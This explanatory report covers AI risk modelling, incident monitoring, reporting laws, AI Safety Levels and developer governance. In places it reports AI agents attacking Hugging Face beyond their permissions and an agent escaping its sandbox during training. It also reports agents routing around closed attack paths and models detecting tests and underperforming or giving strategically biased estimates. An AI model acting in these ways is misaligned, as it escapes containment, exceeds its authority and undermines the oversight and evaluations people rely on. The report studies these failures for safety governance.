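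Even a good assessment may be finished too late to use. It needs specialists in several fields and access to details that developers often keep secret, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that it may require more time and resources than an urgent decision allows.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues went further and calculated the risk in dollars. They modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each calculation has the same four factors:

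expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small changes in these factors can multiply into a large one. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
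| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $25.9 million | 2.6 times |

To calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They estimate the chance of completing each stage, given success at the previous one, and multiply these chances together. Their figures for the risk without AI come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before criminals widely used AI.

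Experts then estimated how AI would change each factor, using tasks from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each. For example, they estimated how many more attackers there would be if AI could solve a particular task. The calculations cover two levels of AI ability. One matches the best published results as of October 2025, when AI could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is that of a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both sets.

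Human experts supplied these estimates for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists. The nine who agreed to take part made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This attack alone could require 50 estimates per person, so for the other eight the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

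The estimated risk at the October 2025 level was higher than the baseline for seven of the nine attacks, and amateur phishing rose the most. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The risk was higher still with the hypothetical AI. The evidence for the phishing result is particularly indirect, because neither set of tests measures skill at deceiving people.

Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million cuts that average by more than 80% without any evidence that the attack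 has become less harmful.

The ransomware result also depended heavily on whether human or simulated experts made the estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In places, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, although they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too.

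The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Experts should usually have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. The simulated experts' errors show that publishing the details can make such criticism possible.

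### Problems that nobody has solved

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of open problems drawn partly from a workshop with 22 experts. The co-authors include developers of PRA for AI and of the nine cyberattack models, so supporters of risk modelling themselves acknowledge these problems.

PRA assumes that analysts can name the main ways a system will fail. They can't do this for a general-purpose AI, which people use in ways its developer never considered. Any list of scenarios will therefore be incomplete, and workshop participants suggested that many current methods produce only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound may be acceptable for comparing two safeguards, but a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper bound.

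Analysts also can't see how an AI model reaches its decisions, and its wrong answers can look right. NASA can rely on physics where it lacks failure records, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

The inputs are also likely to depend on one another. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, but most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Correcting this is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by linking their estimates to the same tests.

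Better experts would help, but few people know enough about both AI and a field such as hacking or biological weapons. Professional forecasters might replace some of these experts, though nobody has shown that forecasters can answer such technical questions. AI models can simulate many experts cheaply, but then one model is estimating the danger of others like it, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may give strategically biased answers.

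The hardest problem is validating the risk estimates. An insurer can check its flood estimates against records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, but victims often hide them, damage estimates differ, and reports rarely show whether AI contributed. Attackers who do not use AI will also become harder to find, so researchers may lose their basis for comparison.

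Researchers can still check individual steps. For example, they could randomly give some novices access to an AI model, set everyone the same hacking challenge and compare the results with the estimate for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the final risk estimate most, and so where better evidence would be most useful. However, an estimate that changes little when the inputs vary can still be wrong.

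### The bioterrorism dispute

The US government had a similar argument over terrorism. In January 2006, the Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, then asked the National Research Council to review it. A presidential directive required regular assessments of this kind, which the government meant to use in dividing its biodefence spending.

The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results of the department's assessment. It also found that the probability models were needlessly complicated, with far more detail than the data could support. A more basic criticism was that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

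A terrorist can respond to a defence. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against anthrax, a terrorist who hears about it may choose a different disease. An analyst who treats the choice of disease as a chance event, like the failure of a valve, would assign each disease the same probability as before and overestimate how much the stockpile reduces the total risk.

The Department of Homeland Security received a draft of the report in January 2008 and wrote its own technical review of it. When the final report came out that September, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it free to decide which ones qualified.

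PRA has a reasonable defence against the criticism about intelligent adversaries. A probability can describe an analyst's uncertainty about a decision as well as the frequency of a random failure. An analyst can say that a group has a 70% chance of choosing anthrax without believing that the group chooses at random. If analysts re-estimate that chance for each proposed defence, an event tree can allow for the terrorists' response. Mathematical mistakes and excess detail are faults in one assessment and could occur with any method. The main alternative, game theory, calculates each side's best move, but analysts must first guess what the attackers want and know.

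This defence is sound in principle but hard to put into practice. With 20 possible safeguards and ten routes of attack, analysts would need 200 new estimates of the attackers' choices, and more for combinations of safeguards. They will be tempted to reuse the old figures, which would bring back the error.

### When attackers adapt

A small example shows how large this error can be. Suppose thieves can try to steal a model's weights in two ways. They can trick an employee into revealing a password, which works 10% of the time, or go through a software supplier, which works 5% of the time. In the past, 90% of attempts have used the password route. The average chance of success is:

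0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095

The developer then introduces physical security keys, which cut the password route's success rate to 1%. If thieves keep their old habits, the average becomes:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014

This is a fall of 85%. But a thief who always picks the best route had a 10% chance of success before and now has a 5% chance through the supplier, a fall of only 50%. A developer who relies on the first calculation would think an attempt is less than a third as likely to succeed as it really is.

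| | Thieves keep their habits | Thieves pick the best route |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Password route cut to 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| Password route cut to 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| Both routes cut to 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The two assumptions also lead to different spending decisions. Once the success rate of the password route is down to 0.05, reducing it further does not stop a thief who picks the best route, because the supplier route is just as good. Once the password route is down to 0.01, fixing the supplier route lowers the overall success rate by 0.04 if thieves adapt, but by only 0.004 if they keep their habits. A developer that assumes fixed habits when thieves adapt would therefore undervalue the supplier fix tenfold.

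Real attackers fall somewhere between these two cases. If half of them switch to the best route after the security keys arrive and the rest keep their habits, the average is 0.032, a fall of 66%. The fraction that switches depends on how easily they can discover what still works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took two days to replace the routes that the company had closed, so it is unrealistic to assume that attackers like these will keep their habits.

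The difference matters more when a thief can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, a thief with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt has a 25% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts. At 5% per attempt, the chance is 64%. AI agents can easily make many attempts, so a developer should be wary of any figure that covers only one.

An estimate that assumes attackers pick the best route can still understate the risk, because it covers only the routes on the list. If an unnoticed third route has an 8% success rate, the security keys reduce the best attacker's chances by just 20%.

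The assumption can also be too pessimistic. Suppose that stolen weights are worth $1 million to a thief and each attempt costs $60,000. At a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $100,000, so the attempt is worthwhile. At 5%, it is $50,000, and a thief who cares only about money would give up. The same security keys would then prevent all of that thief's attacks, although the thief might turn to a competitor with weaker defences. This deterrence may not work on an agent in a test, which may lose little or nothing when an attempt fails.

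The nine cyberattack models only partly account for how attackers adapt. Attackers may have several techniques to choose from within a stage, but they must complete every stage. If a safeguard makes one stage impossible, the calculated risk drops to zero, even though a real attacker might find a way around it. Jackson and colleagues think it is feasible to model how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but someone would have to guess many more inputs.

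AI agents can also make the inputs to a risk calculation less reliable. If an agent recognises that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would in real use. A low success rate in the test would then be weak evidence that the safeguard works.

### What the numbers can support

Some people want to use risk estimates as decision criteria. Jackson was also the lead author of a 2026 proposal to calculate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Lawmakers have also begun to define harm in numbers. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A numerical limit set in advance is harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

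The evidence does not yet support using an estimate to show that a system is below a risk limit. Switching from human to simulated experts could change the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold, and a developer with a product to release would have an incentive to prefer the lower figure. An estimate above the limit is more useful, because if a few known scenarios already exceed it, adding the missing ones can only raise the total. The developer should still check that the result does not come from combining several pessimistic guesses.

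A more modest use is to rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about annual damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. An error that affects every option equally doesn't change the ranking. If analysts estimate twice the true number of thieves, they double the estimated benefit of both the security keys and the supplier checks, so the order stays the same. But an error about how thieves choose between routes can change the order. Analysts should therefore rank safeguards once assuming thieves have fixed habits and once assuming they take the best route, and treat a safeguard as a clear priority only if it does well both times. Where the rankings differ, analysts need to learn more about the thieves before relying on either.

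Others would rather use written scenarios without numbers until the data improve. The bioterrorism assessment supports their caution, since it was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge justified. Writing out the steps of an attack also exposes gaps in the evidence before anyone assigns a probability, and it is sometimes enough for a decision. OpenAI did not need a probability to see that isolated agents should not share a server. But a developer with money for only one of two safeguards has to compare them, and leaving out the numbers hides the developer's guess about which matters more.

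Ranking is therefore the best-supported use of these calculations at present, provided that analysts start from written scenarios and publish their assumptions. NASA's conditional likelihoods, which leave out how often attacks happen, suit this purpose. Analysts can then run a controlled attack to test the estimate for a single step, such as getting past a login, and correct the estimate if the result differs.

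## Can AI incidents be tracked, and models contained, as diseases are?

Risk calculations for AI are hard to check, partly because nobody keeps a full record of what goes wrong. Health agencies have long used incomplete reports to watch for disease outbreaks. They also keep dangerous organisms in laboratories whose precautions match the danger. Researchers have now tried disease surveillance methods on AI incidents, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels.

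### Six phases of an incident

One of the main public records is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports. In October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents. A rise in that number could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested in it.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows an approach from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments could not measure infections precisely, but they could judge roughly which phase an outbreak had reached and choose measures to suit it. The paper defines six phases for a given type of AI incident.

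| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody looked |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less harm |
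| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

A regulator might only monitor incidents during the two earliest phases, but send investigators once incidents are expanding or have settled at a high rate. An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working.

To assign a phase, the researchers correct the number of incidents for late reports and divide it by estimated use. Where necessary, they also adjust for public attention, measured by Google searches. They then apply fixed rules to the resulting rate and its recent trend.

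### The self-driving test

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check this method because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the state's collision reports and to the news-based database, then compared the resulting phases over 85 months.

The phases matched in 15.3% of the months, or 13 out of 85. Some of those matches were probably luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

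κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each source uses each phase. Here it was 9.7%, so:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Most of the disagreement came from incidents missing from the database. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, whereas California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

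The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Slow news coverage does not explain the gap, because shifting one count by up to six months raised the correlation to only 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The database also missed three of the five lasting shifts that the researchers' software found in the state's reports.

The comparison puts the database at a slight disadvantage, because California counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The state's phases are also an imperfect standard, since mileage figures were available for only part of the period. Even so, a regulator who relied only on news reports would have disagreed with the official record about 85% of the time.

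Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports themselves, using their knowledge of the industry. They left out Tesla, because humans were supervising its cars, and looked for companies that started or stopped operating. They identified three turning points: the first reported incident involving Waymo in California in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. By their account, these events explain two of the most important shifts in the statistics.

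The researchers acknowledge that this reading recovered changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They had assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they would probably have missed it if a car had become less safe. They had also analysed the state's collision reports for the same paper, so a panel of outside experts who had never seen those reports would provide a better test.

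### Deepfakes

Most types of AI incident have no official record to compare with the news. Abraham and colleagues used deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as an example. The database contained 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars users gave each project, halving a star's weight every two years. Adjusted for this estimate, incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

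The result held when the researchers changed the two-year half-life and other settings, so those settings are unlikely to have produced it. But this does not show that the database tracks deepfakes any better than it tracked cars. The six-phase rules classified deepfakes as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers used their judgement to change "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

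Knowing the phase is useful only if someone can act on it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its self-driving operations. No company could withdraw deepfake software this way, because programmers had already copied it thousands of times.

### Separating harm from use

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme. An analyst writes a precise question about one kind of harm, estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, and compares how fast harm and exposure grew.

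| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the analyst labels the question "unclassifiable". The scheme needs less data than the six phases because it uses only changes between two periods. If a database always misses the same share of incidents, that share cancels out.

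US regulators recorded 537 self-driving car crashes that met their reporting criteria in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, 1.9 times as many. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage grew by a factor of 3.3, which would mean crashes per mile fell by about 42%. They classify the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 91%.

Their main example is less certain. They asked how often chatbots encourage self-harm or suicide, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support with such thoughts. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million:

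change in harm per conversation = (4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

The rate of harmful responses therefore fell by about 44%, so the trend counts as "mitigating" even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the trend had only a 59% probability of being "mitigating" and a 10% probability of being "escalating". In the remaining cases, it was unclassifiable.

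Even 59% may be too high, because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company published the share of its weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and data on how often its models responded badly, and the researchers applied these figures to every chatbot. They calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so the estimated fall in harm per conversation comes from the improvement OpenAI reported in its own models. If other chatbots improved less, the true trend was worse.

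Misuse is even harder to classify. To judge whether AI is making cyberattacks on large financial firms more dangerous, an analyst would need to know the number of attacks, including failed ones. Attackers do not announce their attempts, and firms have little reason to publicise the ones they stop. Data on successful attacks are also hard to interpret. In annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon, known breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 from one year to the next, while those attributed to large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects changes in who supplied the data, and they decline to classify the trend.

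They also decline to classify investment scams that use deepfakes, although the six-phase study calls deepfakes endemic. The two papers share three co-authors but differ in the scope of their questions and in what they accept as a measure of exposure. GitHub stars show how many programmers like a tool, which is weak evidence of how many people encounter a deepfake, so declining to classify the scams seems better justified.

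AI agents that exceed their permissions at the company developing them should be easier to track, because the developer can count its own runs. Outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate without the number of runs, and they may not have an accurate count of incidents either. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. No court has tested these allegations.

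Analysts also have to agree on what counts as one incident. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could count as a single incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists this among the unsettled questions.

### Designing a reporting system

Better statistics cannot make up for unreported incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail, and identifies seven choices that designers have to make. The table applies these choices to NASA's aviation reporting system and to California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has covered frontier developers since January 2026.

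| Choice | Options | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of each |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users or others, to a regulator or another body | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to the state's emergency services office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and some security |
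| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database without names | Yearly anonymised summaries, and possible penalties for breaking the law |

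Incident reporting systems often need opposite designs for learning and for accountability. A regulator needs penalties to hold companies responsible, but people who fear penalties are less likely to report their own mistakes. Wei and Heim found few systems that combine the two goals, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

Mandatory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Companies also exploit gaps in such rules. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

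But reporting mandates usually cover only incidents that cause severe harm, a small share of those people could learn from. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Other industries have systems for collecting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

A confidential, voluntary system could fill this gap if people used it. America's railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again as the neutral operator, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. The developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. But a system for frontier AI could cover much of the field with only a handful of companies, rather than the hundreds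 that the railways needed.

A good system would also take reports from people outside the developer's security team. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Users may notice a harmful answer that automated monitors missed, and another company may be the first to notice an intruder.

Security incidents need extra care because, as Wei and Heim point out, publishing a security weakness can help attackers, while publishing a safety hazard usually helps people avoid it. They leave security incidents out of their analysis. The Hugging Face attack was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face, so if safety and security incidents were reported through separate channels, someone would have to combine the reports to get a full account.

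### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main AI reporting laws in the European Union and the United States cover a narrow range of incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical or hiring tools | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed |
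| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU defines a serious incident by its results, so near misses do not count. The results that qualify are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them. The EU has moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

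California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 limits to four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

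Under the first of these clauses, a developer whose weights have been stolen does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. This is a serious gap for security planning, because officials could do most to limit the damage in the first few days after a theft. The Hugging Face attack also injured nobody, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded it fell below the reporting threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

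New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but Sidhu and colleagues note that its final law adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An event that doesn't count in California will therefore probably not count in New York. The 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A developer that misreads its own warnings, as OpenAI did in June and July, could argue that its 72 hours had not begun. Illinois will have a similar law from the start of 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law adds independent audits.

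California asks for very little information about each incident. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list omits the number of runs or users, so officials could count incidents but not calculate a rate. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where the public can report incidents confidentially.

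The public will see only part of the information in incident reports. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), and New York plans an annual report that summarises incidents and recommends changes to its law (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). Officials still have discretion over how much they learn from the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

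### AI Safety Levels

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, whereas biosafety levels set precautions before work begins. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy loosely modeled on biosafety levels. It sorted models by danger into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and linked each level to rules for security and release. The table combines the 2023 model descriptions with Anthropic's 2024 security standards.

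| Level | Type of model | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess | No special standard |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine | Stop most opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not states that specifically target the company |
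| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined in 2023 | Not yet defined in 2023 |

In October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy, bringing it closer to biosafety practice. Biologists rank organisms and laboratory precautions on separate scales, called risk groups and biosafety levels. The first version of the policy had used one set of levels for both models and precautions. The revision set capability thresholds for models and used the AI Safety Levels only for sets of safeguards. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education.

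Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. A laboratory should be similarly cautious with an unidentified organism.

The new security measures required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, the speed limit makes them slow to steal. If a model's weights took up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and a thief could send out only 1 million bits per second without raising an alarm, copying them would take about 93 days.

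About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with ready access to the systems that process the weights. The anthrax letters may have exposed the same vulnerability to insiders in biology labs.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It continued to assess its models for catastrophic risks and publish the results, now in Risk Reports, and added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards. It dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

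This differs greatly from biosafety, where a level 2 laboratory may not grow Ebola even if a rival laboratory is about to. Anthropic's position has some logic, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if less careful developers continue. But a biosafety level is useful mainly because it can stop the work, and a rule that depends on competitors' progress is much weaker.

### Where the biosafety comparison fails

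Biosafety levels work because scientists usually know what they are handling. They can identify an organism, look up how it spreads and expect it to behave much the same next month. Scientists still make mistakes, as when the CDC wrongly believed it had killed its anthrax samples, but a second test can reveal such mistakes.

A developer's tests may miss a dangerous ability altogether. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a test with 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of producing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. Tests can also underestimate an ability because the testers wrote poor prompts or the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

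Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for missed abilities with a buffer. The company planned to test a model after each fourfold increase in its effective training compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to set warning signs that would appear at least a sixfold increase in that compute before the dangerous ability. A model that showed no warning signs in one test should then still be safe at the next.

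The buffer covers gains from further training, but a finished model can also become more capable when someone gives it better tools or lets it work with other agents. Investigators of the July 2026 attack thought the agents had achieved things together that a single agent probably could not have. Microbiologists don't have this problem, because a harmless bacterium does not become deadly when a lab buys new equipment.

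A thief can also copy a stolen model's weights perfectly in minutes, and no authority can be sure of finding every copy. A stolen pathogen is worse in one respect, because it can spread from person to person without help, while a large model needs expensive computers to run. Governments may be able to watch for those computers, although a thief could rent them under a false name.

Finally, unlike bacteria, AI agents may search for flaws in their containment. California's complaint describes an incident on 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until staff intervened. Early detection is much less useful if the agent can keep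 working while people decide what to do.

### The case for graded rules

Despite these problems, graded rules let a developer prepare precautions before it needs them. Suppose better security takes 12 months to build and a developer's models will become dangerous in nine. If the developer starts now, it will be exposed for three months, compared with at least 12 if it waits for a test to confirm the danger. It can start once it knows that one of its models will probably cross the threshold, even if it does not know which one.

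Broad levels also allow for some error in the tests. A developer can decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3 without measuring an ability precisely, and it can choose the stricter level when it is unsure, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If the stricter level proves unnecessary, the developer has spent extra money and slowed some research, but it could not recover weights stolen under a level that was too low.

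The levels would be more useful if they also depended on how a model is being used, just as a laboratory's precautions depend on the procedure as well as the organism. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal hacking test, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. A rule based only on the model's abilities would have required the same precautions for that test as for an ordinary conversation with the same model. If the rule had also covered how the model was being used, it could have required stronger isolation, live monitoring and an automatic shutdown before the test began.

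## What helps or blocks adoption inside AI developers?

A rule requiring an automatic shutdown works only if the developer builds the shutdown, gives someone the authority to use it and keeps the rule when a rival is catching up. These conditions depend on risk governance, which is how an organisation assigns responsibility for its risks and checks that people fulfil it. Ziosi and colleagues left governance out of their review of open problems to keep the review manageable. The best evidence comes from what companies did in 2026. Most of it concerns OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face attracted investigators, journalists and a lawsuit. Other developers may have similar weaknesses that nobody has examined as closely.

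### Who owns a risk

OpenAI created its Preparedness team to judge whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, less than two weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report.

The two accounts differ less than this suggests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that in both, senior staff in existing teams each take charge of one subject, such as biological or cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is over whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin's original article said the company's motive was to streamline before selling shares to the public. Its publisher, The Next Web, later added OpenAI's denial and admitted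 that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

NASA also holds one named person responsible for each decision to accept a risk, so OpenAI's arrangement could be an improvement. But some risks fall between two owners, such as an agent that combines hacking skill with a tendency to exceed its instructions. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. NASA had this problem when different centres managed the shuttle's tank and its tiles. Jain could solve it if she has the time and information to combine her staff's assessments, but departures make that harder. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays the Financial Times' report that three senior people, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, had recently left.

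### Warnings that stay inside one team

Before the July attack, some OpenAI staff saw warning signs that the company's leaders either never heard about or did not understand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs and learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says its own staff made the connection. Either way, the first news of the break-in came from outside the company.

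Fear of speaking up does not seem to have been the obstacle, because the on-call staff openly advised in June that nobody needed to stop the run. An anonymous reporting channel would probably have changed little. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to provide one for staff who manage catastrophic risks. The law may help in other cases, as it requires the company to give monthly updates to the person who made the report. Staff at most of the veterans' hospitals in GAO's study did not routinely get feedback of this kind.

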